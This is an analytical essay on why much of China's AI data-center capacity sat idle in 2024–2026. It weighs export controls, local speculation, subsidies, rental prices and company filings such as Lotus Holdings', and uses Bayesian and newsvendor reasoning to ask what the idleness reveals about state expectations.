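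Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* says that Nvidia and Huawei centers are impossible to integrate into a single seamless cloud. That is a strong argument against using them together for one pretraining run, but it is too pessimistic about inference. A small group of chips can handle each user's request, so an operator could send one request to a Huawei center and the next to an Nvidia center. Chen Yili, the CAICT engineer, told the conference covered by the Malay Mail that users should eventually be able to state how much computing they need without worrying about the chips. The carriers' plan for a national network depends on someone writing software that makes this possible.

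Some of the idle machines in western China were ordinary servers that could not have trained a large model. How much they matter depends on whether one counts machines or computing power. AI compute made up 80.8 percent of the total in the eight hubs in early 2025, according to CAICT, and Lian gives an even higher share for Hohhot. But one accelerator can do as many calculations as dozens of ordinary processors, so the remaining fifth could represent a great many machines. The idle servers in a hub may therefore be mostly old equipment, even if official figures show that almost all of its computing power is for AI.

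Skilled staff were scarce as well. Chinese press investigations relayed by Data Center Knowledge found that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work. In April 2026 the consultancy Gartner still described a shortage of tools and skills among Chinese teams managing AI hardware on their own premises. After engineers at China Telecom tuned a Huawei cluster in Shaoguan, each accelerator's output when running a large DeepSeek model rose by 2.5 to 4.3 times, according to CAICT. A center without such engineers could get well under half as much from the same hardware. Big hubs can train their own people, and Lian credits Hohhot with more than 20,000, but few small counties have universities to draw on.

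### Distance and delay

The East Data West Computing program aimed for network delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that many centers had missed the target, especially in the remote west, but CAICT wrote in November 2025 that links between the hubs had "basically" achieved delays of no more than 20 milliseconds. Both may be right, because CAICT was describing links between hubs, and a center in a distant county can have a poor connection to the nearest hub.

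The 20-millisecond target is also stricter than most AI services require. Reuters attributes it to real-time applications such as high-frequency trading. CAICT gives typical limits of 50 milliseconds for text chat and customer service, 100 for spoken conversation with a robot, and 200 for generating images or video. Light covers about 200 kilometers of glass fiber in a millisecond, so a 2,000-kilometer route adds only about 10 milliseconds each way. Training can tolerate far longer delays between the customer and the data center, as long as the accelerators are close together.

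Network delay is a weak general explanation for the idleness. The Strategist argues that western centers cannot process urgent data from the east without making users wait, which is probably true of some centers with bad connections. But Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is 4.2 milliseconds from Beijing over advanced fiber, according to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026). The Strategist more convincingly points out that remote operators had to pay more for transmission capacity and struggled to find local customers.

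Ulanqab also shows that a western site can be useful for advanced AI if it is large enough. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a single campus there has the computing power of 123,000 Nvidia H100s. The campus probably uses Huawei chips, and ByteDance may be the user. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's own campus in Hohhot at 81,000. Both figures are from late 2026, and the landlord in Ulanqab says its campus handles training-related work. Being in the west was much less of a handicap for a data center than being small and remote, with no major tenant.

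### Why advanced chips were scarce

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls. A Chinese county could still put up a data center, connect it to the grid and fill it with weaker chips. Nvidia sold China reduced versions of its products, the H800 and later the H20, to stay within the American limits. The H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, the chip it is based on.

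About a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, according to estimates that Blablová and Rahman cite, and most were these reduced versions. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. CAICT reports that IDC counted more than 2.7 million accelerators sold in China that year. The numbers come from different methods, but the gap is so large that many of the accelerators in IDC's count were probably weaker models. The term "accelerator" includes both chips that frontier developers would compete to buy and chips that they would not want for training at any price.

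Huawei could not make up the difference. American and allied controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips. Blablová and Rahman report that at SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, fewer than half of the advanced chips work, compared with about 90 percent at the Taiwanese company TSMC. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. Dozens of developers also split the limited supply, which made it harder for any of them to assemble a frontier cluster.

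Chinese buyers went to great trouble to get better chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Some of these chips may have gone to speculators who left them in boxes, so the smuggling totals may overstate need. Renting abroad is better evidence of need, because a company has little reason to rent machines in Malaysia if a half-empty center in Gansu can do the same job. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies got 24 percent of their computing power from overseas data centers, according to 정 (2026), in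 *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

Two other estimates suggest that the idle machines were a small part of China's useful capacity by 2026. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted chips and put the supply at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including access to foreign clouds. A colleague separately estimated that China's AI workloads needed 2.8 million. If both figures are roughly right, China had almost no surplus when chips are weighted by computing power. Both could be wrong, and the colleague admits that the second involved a lot of guessing.

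The shortage has since become worse. Since November 19, 2026, overseas data centers have needed an American license to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. That limit is close to the 700 idle accelerators at each center in the example, so the American government treats a rental of that size as too small to need a license. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity.

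Beijing is responsible for part of this shortage. Some H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in the summer of 2026, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Kok and colleagues report that in November the Chinese government was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Meanwhile, western provinces had buildings and power but not enough good chips.

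The total amount of idle capacity therefore greatly overstates what China could have used for frontier training. The main exception is good Nvidia chips in small centers, because their owners can sell them to a company that will install them in a larger cluster. In early 2025 an industry source named Li told MIT Technology Review that project leaders were unloading surplus GPUs, but that "there aren't many buyers," as TechSpot relays. Either those chips were too old, too weak or too expensive, or the big developers needed hardware less urgently then than they did later. Export controls can explain why the best chips were scarce, but not why nobody gathered more of the available ones into large clusters.

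## What could idle capacity reveal about a state's expectations?

The chips may have stayed scattered because nobody with the power to pool them expected frontier training to repay the cost. But small, half-empty data centers could also be left over from a speculative boom, or be space that planners wanted ready before customers arrived.

These explanations concern what people expected before they built, but later events also affect whether a data center sits idle. Prices can fall, a foreign government can ban exports of the best chips, and a rival can open a center in the next county. A mayor who expected many customers and a ministry that expected none for five years could both have ended up with an empty data center in 2024.

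Statements from before construction are therefore better evidence of what the state expected than utilization rates are. Wang Jiandong, a planning official at the State Information Center, told China Securities Journal in June 2022 that East Data West Computing was partly meant to fill more of the data center racks in central and western China. So the program's designers probably did not want more empty racks there. But Wang spoke before ChatGPT's release, mostly about ordinary data centers, and planners may have thought differently about AI centers a year later.

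### Three readings and what each would lead one to expect

One explanation is that local governments and investors built AI centers speculatively, for subsidies, growth figures or quick rental income, without good evidence that customers would come. The Strategist takes roughly this view and blames competition between governments for much of the overbuilding. If that is right, the idle machines are good evidence of local incentives but not of what national leaders expected from AI.

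On the spare-capacity reading, the central government deliberately had more data center capacity built than anyone would use at first, because it expected demand to grow or feared a shortage more than waste. That would imply that officials had high expectations for computing in general, but not that they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

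On the weak-belief reading, central leaders and major investors doubted that frontier training would soon bring returns, so they neither gathered accelerators into large clusters nor funded developers who would have rented them. This could explain why capacity stayed idle, but it poorly explains why anyone built it. An official who expected little from AI had no obvious reason to approve an AI center, so those who built the centers must have had some other motive, such as local speculation.

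| | Speculation | Deliberate spare capacity | Weak belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | A sudden rush after ChatGPT, then cancellations | Steady building to a published schedule | Large training clusters come late, after others have shown that they pay |
| Location | Wherever local officials had land and money, including outside the hubs | Mostly in the hubs, with room to expand | Near the users of everyday AI services |
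| Chip type | Whatever the builder could buy | Buildings and power first, with most chips bought later | Chips for inference and industry, even when better ones are available |
| Central reaction | Alarm and limits on new projects | Patience, and help to keep sites open | Limits on waste, and a push toward practical uses |
| Concentration of chips | Many small clusters with separate owners | A few large sites | No large clusters, even where an owner could assemble one |

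Location is probably the least useful of these tests, because China had reasons to put even model training in the west before the AI boom. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in April 2022 that western data centers should handle "cold" data, which users seldom need at short notice. According to China Electronics News, his examples included model training, log analysis and financial backups, and he said inference belonged in the east.

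Energy policy could also lead the state to put data centers in the same places. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that Beijing now appears to want western data centers to absorb surplus wind and solar power. This motive fits none of the three readings. It could explain why a center is in Inner Mongolia but not why its machines are idle, because an official who wanted to use up surplus electricity would want them running.

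Timing would be more useful evidence if the figures were better. MIIT's 2023 plan implied about 105 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025 (35 percent of a planned total of 300), but CAICT counted 788 by the middle of that year. If builders exceeded the plan sevenfold, central planners cannot have intended most of that capacity. However, the two figures may use different numerical precisions, which could account for much of the gap.

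The weak-belief reading depends most on whether chips are concentrated in large clusters. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China was racing to build AGI. The Believer argued that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if it had enough of them. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, and that someone would have pooled them if investors had believed AGI was near.

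The Skeptic's argument is weaker than it looks, because many of those chips were reduced-performance models, they belonged to many different owners, and speculation would also have left them scattered. A better test is what a single owner with both money and chips did. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Alibaba's site near Zhangjiakou, in one of the eight hubs, holds Nvidia H20s with the computing power of 32,000 H100s. So a large company could concentrate chips within the program, although Alibaba's decision to do so is not direct evidence of what the state believed.

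More than one explanation for idle capacity can be true at once. While Wang was talking about filling empty racks, the city of Qingyang in Gansu planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023, enough for 375 megawatts of equipment. Beijing could have wanted spare capacity in a few hubs while Qingyang speculated and investors in Shanghai doubted that frontier training would be profitable. ChinaTalk's debate ends with a similar warning against treating China as a monolith.

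### How much should idleness change one's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift one's beliefs. It multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not estimates from data.

Suppose that the three readings start out equally likely as the main cause, and that widespread idleness had a probability of 0.8 under speculation, 0.7 under deliberate spare capacity and 0.6 under weak belief. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and the new probability of speculation is:

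0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 0.38

A central government crackdown on new projects, like the NDRC's in 2025, is quite likely if local governments had speculated, and fairly likely if leaders doubted that the centers would be profitable. It is less likely if those leaders had wanted the spare capacity.

| | Speculation | Deliberate spare capacity | Weak belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
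| Chance of idleness under this reading | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability after learning of idleness | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Chance of a crackdown under this reading | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability after learning of a crackdown | 53% | 17% | 30% |

Idle capacity alone barely helps distinguish the three readings, because all of them make it likely. The crackdown is much more informative, but it mostly shifts probability from spare capacity to speculation. It raises the probability of weak belief only from 29 to 30 percent, so determining whether Chinese leaders doubted frontier AI requires other evidence.

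The result also depends heavily on the 0.3 probability of a crackdown if the spare capacity is deliberate. That probability could be higher, because a ministry might want spare capacity in the hubs and still shut down badly run projects in small counties. At 0.6, the final figures would be 45, 30 and 25 percent, and deliberate spare capacity would remain a serious possibility.

The reports of 80 percent idle capacity and of 20 to 30 percent utilization may both come from the same industry talk. If they do, treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice, moving the probabilities after the first step from 38, 33 and 29 percent to 43, 33 and 24 percent without any new information. The example also leaves out motives such as energy policy and regional development, so its percentages show how likely the three explanations are relative to each other, not how likely each is to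 be true.

### When a careful planner builds too much

A low utilization rate does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because a builder who must choose a size before knowing the demand will sometimes build too much, even with a sound method. Economists call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55 each and sells them for $80 before the holiday and $40 afterward. The shop loses $15 on each leftover ornament and misses out on $25 of profit each time it runs out and loses a sale. It should keep adding ornaments to its order until the chance of selling the next one at full price drops below 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5 percent. Given the demand assumed in the notes, it should order seven, even though there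 is a 45 percent chance that customers will want only five or six.

The same method can guide long-term investment in capacity, according to Wolfram's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products*. Suppose that a planner thinks a missing unit of computing power would cost the country four times as much as an idle one. The planner should then build enough to meet demand with this probability:

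4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80

In other words, the planner builds for the 80th percentile of demand. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, that means building 80. Demand will exceed 80 one time in five, and then every unit will be busy. The rest of the time, demand will average 40. Average use is therefore:

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 units, or 60 percent of the 80

Use will be 30 percent or less whenever demand is 24 units or below, which happens 24 percent of the time. So a planner who did everything right would still have almost a one-in-four chance of a result as bad as the one that Reuters' sources described. The chance does not change much if the planner cares more or less about shortages:

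| Cost of a missing unit compared with an idle one | Units built | Average use | Chance that use is 30% or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 50 | 75% | 15% |
| 4 times as high | 80 | 60% | 24% |
| 9 times as high | 90 | 55% | 27% |

This makes it hard to infer the planner's beliefs from a utilization rate. A planner who thinks AI will soon be decisive should see a shortage of capacity as very harmful and build close to the maximum, so strong belief can leave more capacity idle than mild interest would. But a planner can also fear shortages for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as wanting to keep government services running.

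The 24 percent applies to a single bet. If a hundred centers each followed this rule and their demand varied independently, good and bad results would mostly cancel out, and overall use would be very close to 60 percent. A national rate of 20 to 30 percent would then be strong evidence against careful planning. But the centers depended on the same AI market, so demand could easily have fallen short at most of them at once.

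Chinese planners do not treat every empty rack as a failure. A July 2024 action plan from the NDRC, MIIT and other agencies called for a national rack-up rate, the share of racks that are filled, of at least 60 percent by the end of 2025. The 60 percent in the example matches this only by coincidence and measures use rather than filled racks.

### An empty building costs much less than idle chips

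The calculation so far treats all idle capacity as equally expensive, but chips account for most of the money spent on an AI center. That also explains the dispute over electricity, which the NDRC puts at up to 70 percent of operating costs and Irene and Nick put at about 5 percent of total costs.

The lower figure is from their colleague Aqib Zakaria. In ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, Zakaria estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data center in China and running it for three years, with either Huawei's or Nvidia's hardware:

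| Cost over three years | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | $2.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.16 billion | $13.83 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $6.94 billion | $16.61 billion |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 5% | 2% |

The two claims are compatible, because the NDRC was talking only about running costs. In Zakaria's model, these are almost entirely electricity and wages, with electricity making up about 90 percent. That share is too high because the model leaves out maintenance and taxes, but 70 percent is believable.

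A more detailed American model gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. The inputs that Epoch AI lists for the model include an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71 percent, and 14 percent extra power for cooling and other overheads. The yearly electricity bill is then:

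1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

That is about two-thirds of operating costs but only 7 percent of the model's total annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes the cost of the building and servers spread over their useful lives.

Li Xiang of the state power company China Huadian told China Daily that electricity makes up about half of computing businesses' operating costs, which roughly matches the models. Beijing Review (2022) reported a China Mobile manager's estimate that electricity makes up more than half of a data center's total costs. That share is too high for a center full of new accelerators, but it might be right for a company that rents space to tenants who bring their own servers. Alternatively, the manager may have meant operating costs.

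The 5 percent figure is uncertain too, mainly because Huawei and Nvidia do not publish the prices Chinese customers pay. Zakaria's hardware figure may well be too low. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Alibaba's Zhangbei site at $6.4 billion for 169 megawatts of computing equipment, about twice as much per megawatt as Zakaria's Huawei center. At that price, electricity would be an even smaller part of the total.

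Cheap power is therefore a weak reason to put an AI center where few customers will use it. If moving west cut the electricity bill of Zakaria's Huawei center by a third, the owner would save about $117 million over three years, or 1.7 percent of the total cost. A fall in utilization from 60 to 59 percent would cancel the saving. Local officials who applied the NDRC's argument to AI centers after 2022 could have lost a lot of money without having any view about the future of AI.

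Chips also lose their value faster than buildings. Zakaria assumes that accelerators last three years, though some people in the industry expect longer. Epoch AI turns purchase prices into yearly costs by charging 24 percent of the price of servers and 13 percent of the price of a building, which covers both wear and the cost of capital. Applying these rates to Zakaria's Huawei center gives:

- Empty building: $2.40 billion × 0.13 ≈ $0.31 billion a year
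- Building full of idle chips: $0.31 billion + $4.16 billion × 0.24 ≈ $1.31 billion a year

The rates reflect American financing, and a Chinese state-owned company can probably borrow more cheaply. But only a very large error would change the basic result that leaving the chips idle costs about four times as much as leaving the building empty.

A planner who wants spare capacity should therefore build extra space and wait to buy most of the chips. In the earlier example, a missing unit cost four times as much as an idle one. If the idle unit is only an empty building, which costs about 0.24 times as much as a full one, the newsvendor rule gives 4 / (4 + 0.24), or 0.94. The planner would build enough space for the 94th percentile of demand and add chips as customers signed up.

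Inferring a state's expectations from idle capacity does not work if the chips may be impossible to buy later. A planner who expected tighter American export controls had a good reason to stockpile accelerators early, even if some would sit idle. But that planner would have wanted the best chips available and would have kept them where someone could use them together. A few hundred weak accelerators in a remote county do not fit this explanation.

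The difference also affects how long to wait before calling a center a failure. Sixth Tone argues that data centers left over from a speculative boom can be put to new uses, from cloud computing to video games, and reports that a new center in Zhengzhou has given computing vouchers to local technology companies. A building with a good power connection can still be useful if such customers take several years to arrive, but an accelerator from 2023 that had no customers until 2026 would already have used up the three years in Zakaria's model.

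The western center that *Science and Technology Daily* described had both half-empty racks and mostly idle servers. The empty rack space might have been a reasonable provision for growth, but the idle servers are much harder to defend as a precaution. Official statistics can easily obscure this difference. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website equates a data center's utilization rate with its rack-up rate, so a center whose owner had sensibly put off buying chips would look badly underused.

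## Did local incentives and speculation cause the overbuilding?

Local incentives explain fairly well why so many Chinese data centers opened without customers, but less well why the owners filled them with expensive accelerators. An official could take credit for a new building, but somebody also had to believe that the chips would pay for themselves or that a public body would cover the cost.

### From a national priority to a county data center

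*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 American Affairs essay on industrial policy, says that Chinese provincial and city officials advance by delivering visible achievements in sectors the central government favors, and must do so before their postings end. After MIIT and five other agencies set numerical targets for compute in October 2023, a new AI center clearly counted as such an achievement. A center can also be finished within one posting, since construction takes 12 to 24 months, according to Liu Miao, an industry veteran whom Wallstreetcn interviewed. The official who announces a center can therefore usually open it, and a successor may have to deal with any shortage of customers.

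Local governments then compete for builders. The Strategist lists subsidies, cheaper rent, tax breaks and help with housing among their offers. Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) reports that several western and northern regions have added heavily subsidized electricity. Central money can add to the pressure, because a province that wants capital from the 60-billion-yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund usually has to put in its own money, and its officials then need to show results. But that fund dates from 2025, so it can't have caused the rush of 2023 and 2024.

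The last step is an assumption about who will buy the output. A project manager at a server company told Reuters, in a story carried by the Malay Mail, that investors and local governments tended to build without studying the market because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to be the customers. This is one unnamed person's view. American Affairs describes how officials win promotion in general, but doesn't test whether data centers helped anyone's career. The explanation is plausible mainly because it fits the pattern of building.

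Wallstreetcn counted 791 tenders for intelligent computing centers in the first half of 2024, about five times as many as a year earlier. But China's AI compute grew by only 65 percent in the year to June 2024, to more than 76 EFLOPS, according to *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024). At that pace it would have reached about 160 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, about 50 percent more than the 105 EFLOPS that the central plan implied. CAICT's count of 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025 would require a tenfold rise in one year, so much of the apparent sevenfold excess over the plan probably comes from a change in counting. Local builders very likely overshot the plan, but by much less than the official totals suggest.

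### Subsidized power, land and credit

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that some developers had little interest in selling compute. Some resold subsidized electricity to the grid at a premium, and others acquired land to qualify for state-backed loans and left the buildings unused. The magazine relayed these claims from the Chinese press. Its own supporting source was Fang Cunbao, a project manager in Beijing, who said that by late 2024 people in the business were using data center deals to get something else from the government. This is weak evidence of a national pattern, though the incentive was real.

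The electricity claim also makes little sense for a center full of chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 87,600 kilowatt-hours a year. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in the east. Even an operator who could pocket that whole difference would make:

87,600 × (0.43 − 0.19) ≈ 21,000 yuan a year per server

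A comparable server cost around 2.5 million yuan. Nobody would buy one to get the power contract, but a developer might well put up a cheap building for that purpose and leave the racks empty. The same is true of land deals, so both motives can explain a low rack-up rate much better than they explain idle accelerators.

Lenders did finance servers. By November 2024 the seasoning maker Lotus Holdings had drawn almost 500 million yuan from Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank for its computing business, according to the company's stock exchange filing that month. It still owed the bank 195 million yuan in July 2026.

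### A seasoning maker and a dye maker

Lotus, a company best known for monosodium glutamate, was one of the unlikely investors that 36Kr named in its December 2024 article on unrented GPUs. Another was Jiangsu Jinji, which makes dyes. In September 2023 Lotus ordered 330 GPU servers for 693 million yuan, about a third of its revenue for that year and five times its profit. Two months later the securities regulator in Henan province issued a warning and ordered the company to explain itself in public. The regular updates Lotus has filed since then give an unusually detailed picture of one speculative entrant.

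The supplier delivered 12 of the 330 servers. In November 2024 the two companies cancelled the rest, and Lotus blamed American sanctions and a possible chip shortage. That explanation is believable because the United States widened its chip ban three weeks after Lotus placed the order, though a company would also rather give it than blame weak demand.

Lotus's deal with a state customer also failed. In December 2024 it agreed to supply a state-owned firm in Shanghai with 1,545 PFLOPS for five years, for 555 million yuan. The two sides cancelled the contract in April 2025, before Lotus had provided any service, and Lotus cited government policy and changed circumstances. Lotus paid 2 million yuan in compensation, which suggests that the buyer was not the one that backed out. It later reported that a hardware supplier for the project had defaulted.

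Jinji's problem was demand. In January 2024 its subsidiary signed a contract to rent out computing equipment through a company in Shenzhen. By November it had bought equipment rated at 1,696 PFLOPS, according to Gelonghui Finance's *IPioneer Innovation has completed the purchase of first-phase computing power equipment* (2024). Jinji told investors that the partners ended the contract that month because the computing market had changed drastically. This left Jinji with about seventeen times the compute that CAICT considers enough for inference or fine-tuning, and without the partner meant to find users for it.

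Some deals may never have been serious. Huatie, a company that rents out construction equipment, announced a five-year GPU contract worth 3.69 billion yuan with an unnamed Hangzhou customer, then terminated it after six months without any deliveries. In *China's CNY3.69B compute contract canceled amid delivery doubts*, Chen reports questions about whether the deal was genuine.

The stock market gives companies a reason to announce such projects whether or not the projects succeed. Shares in Jinko Power, a solar plant developer, rose about 40 percent in one week of April 2026, around the announcement of its plan for a one-gigawatt computing center in Zhongwei, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The budget is $3.6 billion, but the buildings alone would cost $6 billion at the construction costs in Zakaria's model,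 so someone else would probably have to buy most of the chips.

Lotus eventually found customers. A disclosure in 中国证券报 (2026), which appears to be from Lotus, lists 540 GPU servers with a usage rate of 88.5 percent at the end of 2025 and 97.4 percent at the end of May 2026. The rates for each server model correspond exactly to whole numbers of servers (such as 15 of 19 and 132 of 142), so they almost certainly measure the share of servers that had a customer, not how heavily those servers were used. Most of the 540 were cheap models that cost about 214,000 yuan each.

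The computing business was still small. It brought in 122 million yuan in 2025, or 3.5 percent of Lotus's revenue, according to the broker Zheshang Securities. Its reported profits also depend on the optimistic assumption that the servers in the disclosure lose their value over eight years, compared with three in Zakaria's model. The most common type of expensive server cost about 2.4 million yuan, so its annual depreciation charge is roughly 290,000 yuan instead of 770,000.

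### Did rents really fall from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan?

The best-known price figure also comes from MIT Technology Review, which relayed Chinese reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. The lower number can be checked against Lotus's filings and a market report, *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026), from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company that also follows server rentals.

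| Date | Servers | Monthly rent per server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak | H100, reported by MIT Technology Review | 180,000 yuan |
| January 2024 | 35 servers for four years, Lotus | 75,000 yuan |
| November 2024 | 64 servers for two years, Lotus | 71,000 yuan |
| Early 2025 | H100, reported by MIT Technology Review | 75,000 yuan |
| July 2026 | H100, SMM | 75,000–80,000 yuan |
| July 2026 | 35 servers for three years, Lotus | 75,000 yuan |

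Lotus does not name the chips, and its rents are averages, calculated by dividing contract totals by the number of servers and months. Still, 75,000 yuan a month looks about right for a high-end server. The reported peak of 180,000 yuan has less support. Lotus accepted 75,000 yuan in January 2024, near the height of the boom, so either its servers were weaker than H100s or long leases were much cheaper than the prices in the headlines. Anyone who planned a center around 180,000 yuan a month was probably relying on a price that few long-term customers paid.

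The difference decides whether a center can make money. In August 2024 Lotus agreed to pay 2.55 million yuan per server for 64 machines. Ignoring power, staff and interest, a fully rented server at that price would pay for itself in:

- 2,550,000 / 180,000 ≈ 14 months at the peak rent
- 2,550,000 / 75,000 = 34 months at the lower rent

If the accelerators last three years, an owner charging the lower rent recovers the server's purchase price with two months of income left to cover all other costs. If the server is rented only half the time, the owner never recovers the purchase price.

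A signed lease does not guarantee that the rent will be paid either. One customer leased 35 servers from Lotus in January 2024. When Lotus ended the contracts in July 2026, the customer had paid about 35 million yuan, which covered a little over 13 of the 30 months. Lotus then leased 35 servers, very likely the same ones, to another customer for 75,000 yuan.

Rents for AI chips also fell outside China. Willison (2024) summarizes an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of a company that hosts AI models, in which the price of renting one H100 fell from $8 an hour to $2. Converted to the same unit, the Chinese price fell from about $4.30 to $1.80. Chinese local governments cannot have been the only cause, because prices fell at least as steeply in a market where they had no role. Investors in both places had bought too many chips for the demand at the time.

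Rental prices later recovered both inside and outside China. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March 2026 capacity outside China was almost impossible to rent, and rents were on course to be 30 to 45 percent above their January level. In China, sellers were asking 140,000 yuan a month for servers with the newer H200 by August, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*. But a Chinese computing service provider told SMM in July that no single supplier could deliver 128 H100 servers in one cluster. A cluster of that size has 1,024 GPUs, a tenth of what CAICT recommends for pretraining.

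### Why so many projects were cancelled

Reuters counted 11 canceled data center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following eighteen months, an increase from about one a month to nearly six. Reuters takes the increase as a sign that local governments were growing worried about returns.

The number of projects had also grown, with tenders up fivefold in the first half of 2024, so the chance that any given project would fail may have changed much less than the number of cancellations suggests. Some cancellations had other causes, such as chips that never arrived, and a July 2024 central action plan discouraged large new data centers in cities that had filled less than half of their existing rack space. Canceling a project before buying the chips also wastes far less money than opening a data center without customers. The cancellations are good evidence that people had planned too much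 capacity, but they also reduced how much idle capacity China ended up with.

### Vouchers and competition between provinces

After the centers were built, local governments began subsidizing their use with compute vouchers, which typically refund 30 to 60 percent of what a company spends on renting computing power. The NDRC encouraged vouchers in December 2023, and American Affairs lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong and Henan among the places that now issue them.

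Suppose a startup with a 50 percent voucher rents one server for 75,000 yuan a month. The startup and the city each pay 37,500 yuan, and the operator receives the full rent. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000 (about 1 to 1.4 million yuan), which would cover half the rent on 18 to 25 H100s for a year. That is useful to a small company adapting a model but trivial for a frontier developer.

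Cities compete on the terms of their vouchers. Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million in a single voucher, and Shenzhen covers 50 percent of costs for established firms and up to 60 percent for startups. Beijing refunds 40 percent for Chinese-made compute and 30 percent for foreign compute, so its voucher also supports domestic chipmakers.

Some of this spending creates new users, but some only moves existing users between cities. The Strategist finds that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western cities such as Kunming, which draws customers away from the places that have the most trouble filling their data centers. The richest cities can afford the largest vouchers, so local competition worked against the national plan to move computing west.

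### Guizhou and Shaanxi

Guizhou is the program's showpiece, and accounts of it differ sharply. The Strategist says the province has not made a profit on its data centers despite huge subsidies. It also says Guizhou has heavy debts, corruption in its data industry and an economy that ranks only 22nd among China's provinces. Provincial officials describe rapid growth and, besides the near-tripling of compute in 2025, report 50 data centers built or under construction and more than 22 billion yuan of investment in computing facilities that year, according to China Daily. They are aiming for 190 EFLOPS in 2026.

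These accounts are compatible, because Guizhou could be building quickly and still losing money. The Strategist gives no figures for the losses, and it is unclear what profit would mean for a province, which collects taxes and pays subsidies while companies receive most of the rent. The ranking is also weak evidence, since Guizhou was poor long before it had data centers. But the officials' figures cover only construction, not how much of the capacity has customers.

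American Affairs cites a 517 percent rise in demand for data centers in Gui'an, Guizhou's main cluster, in early 2025, but gives no starting level. The essay treats Guizhou as a success because it specialized in what suited it. That seems broadly right, since Guizhou already had large tenants when other provinces were still looking for them. Guizhou still depended on subsidies, but it is a poor example of building without known demand.

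Shaanxi is a better example. According to The Strategist, this northwestern province is not one of the eight hubs but has cheap electricity, and it built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks for data companies in the hope of becoming a hub later. If this account is correct, Shaanxi's officials acted as if they could still compete for a place in a national plan to concentrate data centers, and the central government cannot have intended the result.

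The Strategist does not say, however, how many of the 22 centers have AI chips or how busy they are. Shaanxi's capital, Xi'an, also has many universities and technology companies that could use some of the capacity. The Strategist puts the subsidies at "millions of yuan," which would be very little for 22 large data centers, given that Lotus agreed to pay 2.55 million yuan for a single server. Either the true figure is much higher or the prospect of hub status mattered more than the subsidies.

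### Was the cause specific to AI?

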